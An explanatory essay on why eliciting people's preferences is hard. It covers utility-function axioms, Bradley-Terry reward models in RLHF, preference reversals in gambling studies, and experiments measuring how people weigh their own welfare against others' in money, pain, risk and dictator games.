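# Why preference elicitation is hard: inconsistent answers about one's own and others' welfare, and about enjoyment and long-run aims

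## Preferences, utility functions and what counts as an inconsistent answer

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone prefers by asking questions, offering choices or watching what the person does. Economists use it to put a price on clean air and wetlands, and AI developers use it to train chatbots on human judgements. In some approaches to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, researchers would ask people what they want, fit a utility function to the answers and have an AI system pursue the outcomes that score highest. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the preferred outcome always has the higher number. But people's answers often conflict, and more questions would resolve some of these conflicts and not others, depending on why the answers conflict.

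The trade-offs between one's own and others' welfare, and between enjoyment and long-run aims, are especially awkward. Suppose an AI assistant that looks after a woman's budget and calendar asks her what share of her money should go to strangers who are worse off than she is, and whether her evenings should go to films, which she enjoys, or to Portuguese, which she has wanted to speak for years. She answers a tenth, and Portuguese. A week later the assistant offers to send £250 of her £2,500 pay to a charity, and she refuses because it is too much. On Tuesday at nine she puts on a film. Her behaviour is not odd, but no single ranking of the options reproduces all four responses, unless the assistant counts a film on a Tuesday when she is tired as a different option from a film at other times.

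### When a utility function exists

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular person rates one thing above another. "Films are good" is not a preference because it makes no comparison. "Films are better than grammar drills" is not a preference either if it is meant as a fact about value, because it doesn't express a particular person's evaluation.

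A utility function can represent a person's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options A and B, she prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent between them. Having no view is not the same as being indifferent, and it violates completeness. Transitivity means that if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then she finds A at least as good as C. When the number of options is finite, the two conditions are also sufficient, because the options can be ranked from worst to best and numbered in order, with ties given the same number. Both conditions are necessary because, of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal, and "at least as large as" is transitive.

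A complete and transitive ranking of infinitely many options may still have no standard utility function that represents it, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* credits to the economist Gérard Debreu. Suppose someone prefers any gain to strangers, however small, to any sum for herself, and considers her own comfort only to break ties. If both quantities can vary continuously, no standard utility function represents her ranking. Economists usually rule out such cases by assuming continuity, which means roughly that a small enough change in an option never overturns a strict preference.

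Transitivity can fail for ordinary reasons. The encyclopedia's example is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between them, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Similarly, someone could be indifferent to each one-penny increase in a donation but not to the total increase.

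### What gambles add

A ranking doesn't show how much more someone prefers one option to another. If the woman puts Portuguese above films and films above overtime, the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 900, 2, 1 represent her preferences equally well. An assistant that has to act under uncertainty needs more than this. A language course may fail, so the assistant needs to know how large a chance of success would make up for the lost films.

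According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order of a person's preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the idea in 1944. The procedure assigns 100 to the best outcome, speaking Portuguese by summer, and 0 to the worst, a run of wasted evenings. She then chooses between films for certain and a course that works with probability p and otherwise wastes her evenings, and p is raised or lowered until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.6, films get 60.

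Four axioms guarantee that numbers found this way are consistent with one another. Two are completeness and transitivity again, now applied to gambles as well as sure things. Continuity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B, so a point of indifference like the 0.6 always exists. Independence requires that mixing the same third thing into both options leaves her preference between them unchanged. If she prefers a film to a grammar drill, she also prefers a coin toss between a film and a walk to a coin toss between a drill and a walk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that when someone's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's u multiplied by its probability. Only the zero point and the unit of u are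 arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so comparisons between differences are meaningful. For example, the step from wasted evenings to films (60) is one and a half times the step from films to Portuguese (40).

Whether that "one and a half times" measures how strongly she feels is another matter. The 0.6 reflects her liking for films and also her distaste for risk, and nothing in the procedure separates the two. The survey *Expected utility* (2002) collects some early warnings: Leonard Savage cautioned against confusing this kind of utility with the older notion of utility in riskless situations, and Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* adds that someone's choices can satisfy such axioms while the derived function has little to do with what she actually desires. (Whether a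 rational agent must satisfy the axioms at all is a separate dispute.)

### Scores from ordinary comparisons

AI developers mostly skip the gambles. They collect plain comparisons and get the distances from somewhere else, namely from how often people disagree with each other or with themselves. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden strength, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Taking logarithms turns strengths into scores r, and the model becomes

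log [ P(A over B) / P(B over A) ] = r(A) − r(B).

The log-odds of choosing A over B equal A's score minus B's. If the woman picks Portuguese over films three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference in scores is about 1.1. If she picks it 99 times in 100, the difference is about 4.6. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the odds.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this to chatbots. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, so that preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the goal of this step as matching the reward model's win probabilities to the human win rates in the data. The developers then train the chatbot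 to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Nobody in this process states how good a response is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the reward model only has to rank pairs correctly, and that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are. For example, an annotator may prefer a confident answer that is wrong.

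*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves that the Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to fixed scores plus random logistic noise. The model therefore treats every departure from a person's usual answer as noise, and the amount of noise determines the distance between options. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's other assumptions: preferences are transitive, there is no separate category for "equally good", an option's score is the same whatever the alternatives, and one number represents all of a response's qualities.

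### Five things that go by the name of inconsistency

Inconsistent answers are easy to handle when they come from random error. The woman has a settled view but occasionally misreads a question or taps the wrong button. Her mistakes go in both directions and average out with repetition. In this case the Bradley-Terry model is close to right, and collecting more data solves the problem.

She may instead have no opinion. Asked which of two unfamiliar charities should get her money, she will probably name one, to be polite or to finish sooner. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude, and *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of it in AI training data. If she picks at random, the two charities get nearly equal scores, just as they would if she had considered both and been indifferent. If she always picks the first name on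 the screen, and the same name always comes first, the scores show a preference she does not have. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude such answers or give them less weight.

A different problem arises when her answer depends on how the question is asked. Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference. She violated it by naming a tenth when the assistant asked for a figure but refusing when the assistant presented the same tenth as an offer. If she does this every time, neither answer is a slip, and asking again won't resolve the conflict. A function fitted to the pooled answers will give a value between the two that depends on how many questions of each kind the designers asked.

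The choice between the film and the Portuguese may be a conflict between two things she cares about, rest and the language, and she may have no rate for trading one against the other. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this a preferential gap: she prefers neither option, but she is not indifferent either. If she were indifferent, adding a free ice cream to the film should make her choose it, whereas in a gap the ice cream changes nothing. A utility function cannot represent a gap, because it gives each option a number and any two numbers are either ordered or equal. Fitting one to her answers will therefore produce an exchange rate whether or not she has one. Reflection can resolve some gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of incompleteness: the kind that reflection or better information would resolve in exactly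 one way, the kind that could be resolved in several ways, and the kind that cannot be resolved. Its example of the last is a person who cannot say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than losing the giant panda.

Finally, she may change her mind. She might drop Portuguese in March because the job in Lisbon fell through. Her January answers were accurate when she gave them, but pooling them with her April answers would suggest a lukewarm interest in Portuguese that she never had. The assistant needs the date of each answer and a rule for deciding which answers still count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that much current alignment practice treats preferences as static.

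A 60–40 split between films and Portuguese could come from any of the five, which makes it hard to fit a function to the answers. One possible response is to use a more complex statistical model, with separate parameters for each annotator and each item. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this as an objection to their own view. They accept that the tools exist and that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. They reply that different kinds of response need different handling, and that a single noise distribution hides the differences between them. That seems right, though the objection still has some force when answers vary with the way the question is asked. Designers could record the method of asking as a variable and estimate its effect. They would then have one function per method, and would still have to decide which one the AI system should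 pursue.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence that the way people are asked can change their answers systematically comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets with about the same expected value. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1, while the long shot offered a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2. They asked 173 male students which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets again one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

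If both answers come from one set of values, the bet a student chooses should also get the higher price. The students chose the safe bet about half the time. But 127 of them (73%) priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. They rated their preferences just as strong in the pairs where they later reversed as in the others, so they had not been undecided when choosing.

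Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether error alone could explain these reversals. In their model, a student truly favours the safe bet with probability p, whether choosing or pricing, but misreports that preference at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The frequencies of the four possible combinations of choice and price then determine p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.25. Their three experiments gave values between 0.270 and 0.315, so no value of p fits. The model comes closest at p = 0.5, where it predicts equally many reversals in each direction. But in the first experiment, 42.5% of responses paired a choice of the safe bet with a higher price for the long shot, while 3.1% showed the opposite reversal.

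In the second experiment, the 66 students in the analysis named the most they would pay to play each bet. Reversals were less frequent than in the first experiment, but choices and bids varied with different features of the bets. Students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss and 34% of the time when it carried the smaller one. The difference in losses had no such effect on their bids. Bids were higher when the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, but the relative size of the prizes had almost no relation to choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that a person setting a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts downward, usually not far enough, while a choice between two bets has no such starting point.

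In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money after long instructions and several chances to revise. Six always reversed in the expected direction and five sometimes did. The experimenters then interviewed those eleven and tried to talk them out of their reversals. A transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made available shows one student who had chosen the safe bet all three times, had priced it at 400 points each time, and had priced the long shot at 500, 650 and then 550. Someone with those values is open to what decision theorists call a money pump. If someone sells him the long shot for 550, lets him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buys that back for 400, he has lost 150 points without playing either bet. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing about the money pump. Two refused and insisted that their answers reflected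 their real feelings about the bets.

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes economists' attempts to eliminate preference reversals. Slovic and Lichtenstein had already found them among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of those who chose the safe bet in one pair set a higher price on the other. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen objections, including weak incentives and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists. They designed a study to meet these objections and still got reversals, as did other economists who raised the stakes. Reversals eventually disappeared in a market with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This limits the finding, but it is unclear whether the traders learned what the bets were worth to them or only that mismatched answers cost money. People also get no such training in deciding how much to give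 to strangers.

Slovic also describes a test of which axiom fails. A reversal could mean that a person's preferences are intransitive, meaning they run in a circle, or that the person values the same bet differently when choosing than when pricing, which violates procedure invariance. To separate the two, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) added a fixed sum of cash, set between a person's two prices, and asked people to choose between the cash and each bet. Only 10% of the reversals were intransitive. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, mostly because people overpriced the long shot. They named a price for it, then chose a smaller sum of cash over the bet. Noise still plays some part. In *Preference Reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) found that choices involved in reversals take longer, and they attribute the whole pattern to imprecise evaluations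 combined with overpricing.

### Preferences that people build while answering

The same inconsistencies appear when no gambling is involved. In the 1990 study, most people (74%) chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, yet about as many (75%) put the higher cash price on the later payment. Slovic reports that 67% of people given a road-safety problem chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in so that the two programmes were equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. The study closest to the example of the woman and her charity compared cleaner air with a better computer. People tended to choose the cleaner air but put the higher price on the computer, and 41% did both. The proposed explanation is that people think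 of reasons when they choose, and the reasons for clean air are nobler, but they think of prices when they set a price, and everyone has seen a price on a computer. An assistant would conclude that these people were rather public-spirited if it asked them for choices, and the opposite if it asked them for prices.

Slovic argues that in such cases people construct a preference when asked, rather than report a finished one. They build it from whatever the question makes easy to consider, such as a starting number to adjust or the one feature that seems most important. A constructed preference differs from having no opinion, since the considerations that go into it are the person's own. She already cares about clean air and about money, but has not settled how much weight to give each until someone asks. Slovic limits the claim to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar,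 with jobs, homes and surgery among his examples, and it would be a stretch to apply it to someone's liking for tea over coffee.

If he is right, more careful measurement will not uncover a true function underneath the conflicting answers, and the people asking the questions are partly responsible for the answers they get. Slovic quotes a proposal he made with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein that designers of surveys that put a money value on nature should work as "architects" of a defensible value rather than as archaeologists. The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw the same problem in medicine. By informing a patient and framing the options, a doctor helps form the preference that she then respects as the patient's own. MacLean thought doctors should do this consciously and without domination, but he had no simple guidelines for how.

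## How people weigh their own welfare against others' in money, pain and risk

To spend the woman's money on strangers as she would wish, the assistant in the earlier example needs to know how much their welfare counts for her. Psychologists call this weight the welfare trade-off ratio and use the letter λ (lambda) for it. It is the weight a person puts on one unit of someone else's welfare relative to one unit of their own:

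u = own welfare + λ × the other person's welfare.

If λ is 0, she ignores the other person. If it is 1, she weighs both equally, and above 1, she gives the other person more weight than herself. A negative λ means she would give something up to make the other person worse off.

The simplest way to measure λ, the weight a person gives another's welfare relative to their own, is to offer a choice. Suppose someone can keep $5 or send $10 to a friend. Keeping the money gives her a utility of 5 and sending it gives 10λ, so if she sends it, her λ for that friend is above 0.5. If she keeps it, λ is below 0.5, but it could be 0.4 or −2. Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, calculate that a researcher would need 49 such choices to get within 0.1 of the true value, if it lies between −2 and 3. The 0.5 threshold assumes that a dollar does the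 friend as much good as it does her. If he is broke and each dollar does him twice as much good, sending the $10 only shows that λ is above 0.25.

### Getting λ from one answer

Qi and colleagues get λ from a single answer with a device they call the Lambda Slider. A participant drags a handle along a line and watches two bars, one for her own payoff and one for the other person's. At position x, which runs from −2 to 2, the payoffs are

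own payoff = 70 − 11.25x²

other person's payoff = 50 + 22.5x.

Each step to the right adds the same amount to the other person's payoff but costs the participant more than the step before. The slopes of the two formulas are −22.5x and 22.5, so at position x she pays x units for each unit the other person gains. Giving is almost free near 0 but costs two for one at 2. Someone with a λ of 0.6 should move right until giving costs her 0.6 units per unit gained, which happens at x = 0.6. Only someone with a negative λ would go left of 0, where she pays to reduce the other person's payoff.

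In their first experiment, 30 people online each named ten people they knew, including two adversaries, and set the slider twice for each one, with imaginary payoffs. The correlation between the two settings was 0.86, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The average λ was also 0.86 for the person closest to the participant and −0.86 for the most distant person, which means participants would have paid an average of about 86 cents to take a dollar away from that person.

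Qi and colleagues then tested whether participants were comparing the payoffs or just using the slider as a scale from mean to nice. With 16 other people, they shifted the range of x so that the same λ lay at a different place on the line. The participants' settings shifted too, and a constant λ fitted them far better than a scale from mean to nice. In a third experiment, 76 people split a real $2 between themselves and a relief fund for the 2023 wildfires in Maui. Their donations had a correlation of 0.45 with the λ they had shown towards one victim of the fires. That is respectable for an imaginary choice on a slider, but it leaves most of the variation in giving unexplained.

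An older line of research measures nearly the same thing under the name social value orientation. Its researchers treated concern for others as a stable trait, shown towards an unidentified stranger, and sorted people into types such as competitive, selfish, prosocial and altruistic. λ can differ from one relationship to the next, but Qi and colleagues consider this distinction mostly historical. The leading test, the SVO Slider Measure, combines six answers into one angle, and a larger angle means more concern for the other person. It is more repeatable than a single Lambda Slider setting (0.95), though the average of three settings should do about as well. Its steps are also coarse enough that, in principle, someone with a λ of 0.5 and someone with a λ of 0.9 would answer all six questions identically.

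### Whether giving fits a utility function

A person can give the same answer to the same question twice and still make choices that no utility function fits. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, looked for such choices by varying how much it cost to give. They asked 176 students from economics courses to divide tokens with an anonymous fellow student. In one problem, a student had 60 tokens, worth 1 point each if she kept them and 2 points each if she gave them away. Each point was worth ten cents, and the experimenters paid out one problem chosen at random. Students in the first four sessions faced eight problems, and those in the fifth faced eleven. Across the eleven, giving the other student one more point cost between a quarter of a point and four points.

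When each point given to the other student cost them one point, the students gave away 23% of their tokens, about the same share as in earlier experiments. They gave more when giving was cheaper. With 40 tokens to divide, they passed an average of 8 when each point for the other student cost them three points, and 12.8 when it cost a third of a point.

Andreoni and Miller checked each student's choices against the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If a student picks A when she could have had B, she presumably likes A at least as much as B. If she also picks B when she could have had C, the two choices form a chain, and she presumably likes A at least as much as C. GARP requires that if a chain leads from A to B, she never picks B when she could have had A with something to spare.

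Two of the actual problems, each with 40 tokens, show what a GARP violation looks like. In the first, a token is worth 3 points to the student who holds it and 1 point to the other student if she passes it on. In the second, these values are reversed. Suppose she holds 5 tokens and passes 35 in the first problem, which gives her 15 points and the other student 35. In the second she holds 35 and passes 5, which gives her 35 points and the other student 15. Both students would have earned more than in the second result if she had held 12 tokens in the first problem (36 points for her and 28 for the other student), and more than in the first result if she had held 16 in the second problem (16 and 72). Each choice therefore implies that she prefers its result to the other one, and no utility function that rises with both payoffs can produce both choices. If a student never violates GARP in problems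 like these, some well-behaved utility function fits all her choices.

Eighteen of the 176 students made choices that contradicted each other. For 14 of them, an arbitrarily small change in their choices would have removed the contradiction. Andreoni and Miller measured the severity of the contradictions with an index of how much the budgets would have to shrink to eliminate them, where 1 means no shrinking. Only three students scored below 0.95, the threshold Andreoni and Miller had adopted, and the lowest score was 0.83.

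To check that the test was not too easy to pass, Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 students who chose at random. Of these, 78.1% violated the axioms on eight problems and 94.7% on eleven. Uniformly random choice may be too weak a comparison, since real students often keep everything or split evenly. But when the simulated students' answers were drawn at random from real students' answers to each problem, 76.4% still failed on eight problems and 85.7% on eleven. The real students' consistency therefore came from how each person's answers fitted together.

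The students' choices differed from one another, however. Forty students always kept everything, 25 always equalised the payoffs, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever got more points for them, which maximises the total. Together they make up 43% of the sample. If each of the other students is counted under the pattern they came closest to, about 47% of all the students were selfish, 30% equalised the payoffs and 22% maximised the total. The table shows what a student who follows each pattern exactly does in the two 40-token problems.

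| Type | Giving costs 3 points per point | Giving costs a third of a point per point | Constant λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 120 for self, 0 for the other | 40 for self, 0 for the other | 0 |
| Equal-splitting | 30 for each | 30 for each | None |
| Total-maximising | 120 for self, 0 for the other | 0 for self, 120 for the other | 1 |

The equal splitter's choices are perfectly consistent, but no single λ fits them. In the first problem, passing one token fewer would have left her with 33 points and the other student with 29. She gave up those 3 points to add 1 to the other student's payoff, which makes sense only if her λ is at least 3. In the second problem, passing one more token would have taken 1 point from her and added 3 to the other student's payoff. She declined, which makes sense only if her λ is at most a third. Her choices do fit a utility function equal to the smaller of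 the two payoffs. This function ranks every division of the points, but the rate at which she trades her own points for the other student's depends on who is ahead.

Many people are partly like this. On the Lambda Slider, settings bunched at the position where the two payoffs were equal, so Qi and colleagues added a penalty for inequality to the formula. If γ is the strength of the penalty,

u = own payoff + λ × the other person's payoff − γ × the gap between them.

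They then gave the 76 participants in the third experiment three sliders. The participant always received more than the other person on the first and always less on the second, while on the third, who received more depended on the setting. The same participants chose an average setting of 1.04 when they were always ahead and 0.08 when they were always behind. With λ alone, this would suggest that they valued the same people as much as themselves on one slider and hardly at all on another. But giving also narrows the gap when a participant is ahead, so they should stop at (λ + γ)/(1 − γ), and widens it when they are behind, so they should stop at (λ − γ)/(1 + γ). Both averages then fit a λ of about 0.41 and a γ of about 0.31, if the whole group is treated as a single person. This kind of inconsistency is fixable because one extra term in the utility function accounts for most of it. Without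 that term, designers' estimates of λ would depend on which payoffs they happened to use.

Being behind can even lead people to give up money so that someone else gets less. In their last session, Andreoni and Miller fixed the division of points and let students choose the value of a point, from nothing to ten cents. A student with 10 points to the other's 130 could earn $1 while the other earned $13, or lower the value of a point and make both of them poorer. They put the share of people with such preferences at 23%.

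Andreoni and Miller's finding is strong evidence that people's choices about giving can be as consistent as their choices about what to buy. But each student answered only one type of question, in a single session of about an hour. Andreoni and Miller left open how preferences change with anonymity, framing or the rules of the game, and later experimenters found that people divide money differently when they can take it as well as give it.

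### The price of a stranger's pain

In experiments, most people give a stranger's payoff less weight than their own, but they seem to give a stranger's pain more weight than their own. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, began by finding a level of electric shock that was mildly painful but tolerable for each volunteer. The volunteer then made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The money was always for the volunteer, but the shocks were sometimes for the volunteer and sometimes for an anonymous stranger. At the end, the computer picked one of the choices and carried it out.

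Apart from an adjustment for losses, the model that Crockett and colleagues fitted has one main parameter, κ (kappa), for how much a person minds shocks relative to money. If an option brings Δm more money and Δs more shocks, its extra value is

(1 − κ)Δm − κΔs.

The person is indifferent when this is zero, which happens when each extra shock comes with κ/(1 − κ) in extra money, so this amount is their price for a shock. Crockett and colleagues estimated κ separately for shocks to oneself and to the stranger. In one of their two studies, volunteers on a placebo priced a shock at 35p for themselves and 44p for the stranger. If money is worth the same to them in both cases, they weigh a stranger's shock 44/35 times as heavily as their own, which makes λ about 1.26.

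The studies tested how drugs affected these prices. Citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin activity, raised both prices considerably, to 60p for oneself and 73p for a stranger, but barely changed their ratio (1.22). Levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, reduced the difference between the two prices until it was no longer statistically significant. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018) report in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* that Crockett's group found the higher price for strangers in several studies, and that an independent group found it with a different method.

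### Whether guilt inflates the price

A λ of 1.26 would mean that people care more about a stranger's pain than about their own, which is hard to reconcile with how they otherwise treat strangers. Yu and colleagues offer two explanations. People may find a stranger's pain worse than their own, or they may value money less when they get it by hurting someone else, because of guilt or the prospect of blame. In the second case, the experiment would be measuring this drop in the value of money, either instead of λ or as well as λ.

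The choices alone cannot settle this. Suppose guilt makes money lose a fraction g of its value when someone earns it through another person's pain. The ratio of the two prices is then λ/(1 − g). A ratio of 1.26 could mean that λ is 1.26 and g is 0, that λ is 1 and g is about 0.2, or that λ is 0.63 and g is 0.5.

Brain scans gave some support to the guilt explanation. Yu and colleagues describe a study in which the dorsal striatum, a region involved in valuing rewards, responded less to money earned by shocking a stranger than to money earned by shocking oneself. People with a larger drop in response also tended to have a larger difference between their κ for the stranger and their κ for themselves. The researchers found no region where the response to the stranger's pain relative to one's own varied with that difference in κ. These findings are correlations, and scans cannot show how much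 of the price is due to guilt.

Crockett and colleagues had suggested another explanation, uncertainty about the stranger's pain. A volunteer knows how much a shock hurts her but can only guess how much it hurts a stranger. If it might hurt the stranger far more, she may refuse some shocks to be safe. People who put a higher price on the stranger's shocks tended to take longer over those choices than over choices about their own, as one would expect if they were unsure. This explanation requires neither guilt nor unusual concern, and λ could be exactly 1.

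A further experiment shows that the effect depends on whether people are gaining or losing money. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, gave 80 students in Beijing choices about gains and losses. In a gain trial, a student might choose between ¥15 with ten shocks and ¥10 with five. The matching loss trial offered a loss of ¥10 with ten shocks or a loss of ¥15 with five. Either way, accepting five extra shocks leaves the student ¥5 better off. The students gave up more money to spare a stranger than to spare themselves when the choice was about gains, but there was no significant difference when it was about losses. The result was the same in a second group of 46 men after they took a placebo.

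Loss aversion, people's usual tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, would not explain the change. It would make money matter more in every loss trial, whoever received the shocks, so both prices would fall in proportion and the stranger's would still be higher. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the weights on money and shocks separately. The weight on money differed between self and stranger by a similar amount for gains and losses, while the weight on shocks differed only for gains.

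Zhang and colleagues' explanation is close to the guilt objection. They asked the second group whether the task felt more like harming the other person or helping them, and the men on the placebo rated the gain trials as more harmful than the loss trials. Taking extra money for someone else's shocks looks like profiting from harm, while letting them be shocked to avoid a bigger loss looks more like refusing to make a sacrifice. When the same men took oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, they rated the loss trials as more harmful than they had on the placebo, and they again gave up more money for the stranger than for themselves.

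The objection therefore succeeds against the simplest reading of the shock experiments, that 1.26 is just the weight of a stranger's pain. If it were, it shouldn't matter whether the money was a gain or a smaller loss. How guilt works is less clear. The brain scans suggest that it makes the money less attractive, while Zhang and colleagues' estimates suggest that it makes the shocks count for more. The objection also doesn't show that people care less about a stranger's pain than about their own. The students treated the two about equally in the loss trials, which would put λ near 1, although those trials may involve some guilt too.

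### Risk of death

Asking about benefits that don't require hurting anyone is one way to avoid the guilt problem. Long and Krause (2017), in *Altruism by age and social proximity*, did this in two surveys of representative samples of Americans. In the first, 496 people imagined that a company was giving out ten medical products or safety inventions, each lowering the recipient's risk of dying in the next ten years by 1 in 1,000. They divided the ten between themselves and another person, such as a close friend in his thirties or a stranger abroad. They also divided ten lottery tickets, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $25,000. On average, they gave away 4.3 of the products and 2.8 of the tickets.

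The second survey, of 1,144 people, came closer to measuring λ. A respondent might be asked to choose between eight safety products for herself and eight for an acquaintance in her forties. The numbers then changed until her answer switched. If she chose six for herself over eight for the acquaintance, but eight for the acquaintance over five for herself, her λ was between 5/8 and 6/8.

For strangers in the United States, the median rates ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 for the risk of death, depending on the stranger's age, and from 0.1 to 0.4 for the lottery tickets. Within the respondent's immediate family, most of the medians for the risk of death were close to 1 for adults, but they were 3.7 for the youngest children and 11 for those aged five to nine. So the weight on a stranger was higher for survival than for money, as in the experiments with pain, but without the guilt it was usually below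 1.

Across all relationships, the mean rate for the risk of death was 3.0, although more than half of the answers were below 1. Some respondents always chose the other person, even when they could have had fifteen products for themselves instead of one for the other person. Long and Krause had to assign these answers a number and picked 20, which raised the mean. A system fitted to the mean would treat Americans as valuing other people's survival three times as much as their own.

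A single λ could in principle explain the difference between survival and money, because λ weights welfare and respondents may believe that money does the other person less good than it does them. If they thought a lottery win would do a stranger 40% as much good, a λ of 0.5 would produce rates of 0.5 for safety products and 0.2 for tickets. This explanation is hard to believe for strangers in other countries, who are on average poorer than Americans and should benefit more from the money. Yet the median rates for them were only 0.1 to 0.2 for tickets, against 0.2 to 0.9 for the risk of death. Long and Krause suggest that people may be more comfortable protecting someone's health than giving them money to spend as they like. If so, people care about which goods others receive as well as how much those goods help them, and a utility function would need a separate weight for each good.

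The choices were hypothetical, and the wording of the survey had some influence on the answers. Respondents whose first question about the risk of death offered the other person twice as much as it offered them had slightly lower rates than those who started from an equal offer. The tickets are also an awkward stand-in for money when the recipient is a small child.

The differences between goods appeared within individuals as well as in the averages. Of the 63 people in the first survey who never gave away a ticket, 31 gave someone else more than half of the safety products at least once. Long and Krause report that about four-fifths of the variation their model could explain came from stable differences between people, and roughly a tenth from whether the question was about health or wealth. People who were generous in one setting were mostly generous in others, but how someone divided money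 would have poorly predicted how much of their own safety they would give up.

### The same people, pain and effort

Contreras-Huerta, Lockwood and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, compared pain with effort. They recruited 325 people online, in two samples, and gave each two tasks. One was a hypothetical version of the shock experiment. In the other, participants chose between resting for ten seconds to earn one credit and ticking a set number of boxes to earn more. The credits were worth real money, and on half of the trials they went to another person.

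In the shock task, participants chose the less painful option more often when the shocks were for the other person (46% of trials against 37% in the first sample, and 42% against 37% in the second). In the effort task, the same people favored themselves. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how quickly effort reduced the value of a reward, and on average it did so about five times as fast when the reward was for someone else. If ticking boxes is equally burdensome whoever gets the money, that corresponds to a λ of about 0.2.

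The contrast may be partly due to the shocks being imaginary and the box-ticking real, although people in the laboratory also put strangers first when the shocks were real. More importantly, a selfish choice in the shock task hurts someone, while in the box-ticking task it only fails to help them. Many people consider hurting someone worse than failing to help, and a person with that view can consistently put a stranger first in the shock task and second in the box-ticking task. But her utility function would have to account for how an outcome came about, as well as how much welfare each person ends up with.

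People who favoured the other person more than most in the shock task also tended to do so in the effort task, with a correlation of 0.33. How much people minded shocks to themselves was more weakly correlated with how much they minded working for themselves, at 0.18, so a general dislike of pain and effort doesn't explain the first correlation. An assistant that had watched someone make one kind of choice could therefore roughly guess whether she would be more or less generous than other people in the other kind, but not whether she would weigh a stranger's interests more than her own or only a fifth as much.

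## How added options, avoidable knowledge and assigned roles change the answer

Andreoni and Miller's students could give money to another student but not take any. When economists added an option to take, much of the giving disappeared, even though a person who wants to give has no use for that option. People also share less when they can avoid finding out what their choice does to someone else, and many answer differently as policymakers than as private persons.

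### Adding an option to take

These experiments use the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides money and the other has to accept the result. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, ran four versions with students at the University of Maryland. In the first, both players received $5 and the dictator received another $5, which she could keep or share in steps of 50 cents. In the second, she could also take $1 from the other player, and in the third, up to $5. The fourth offered the same options as the third, but the dictator first earned $10 and the other player $5 by sorting mail for a charity appeal for half an hour.

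| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Selfishness could explain the falling averages, because a dictator who keeps everything when she can only give should take as much as she can when taking is possible. But adding that option should not have changed the share of dictators who give.

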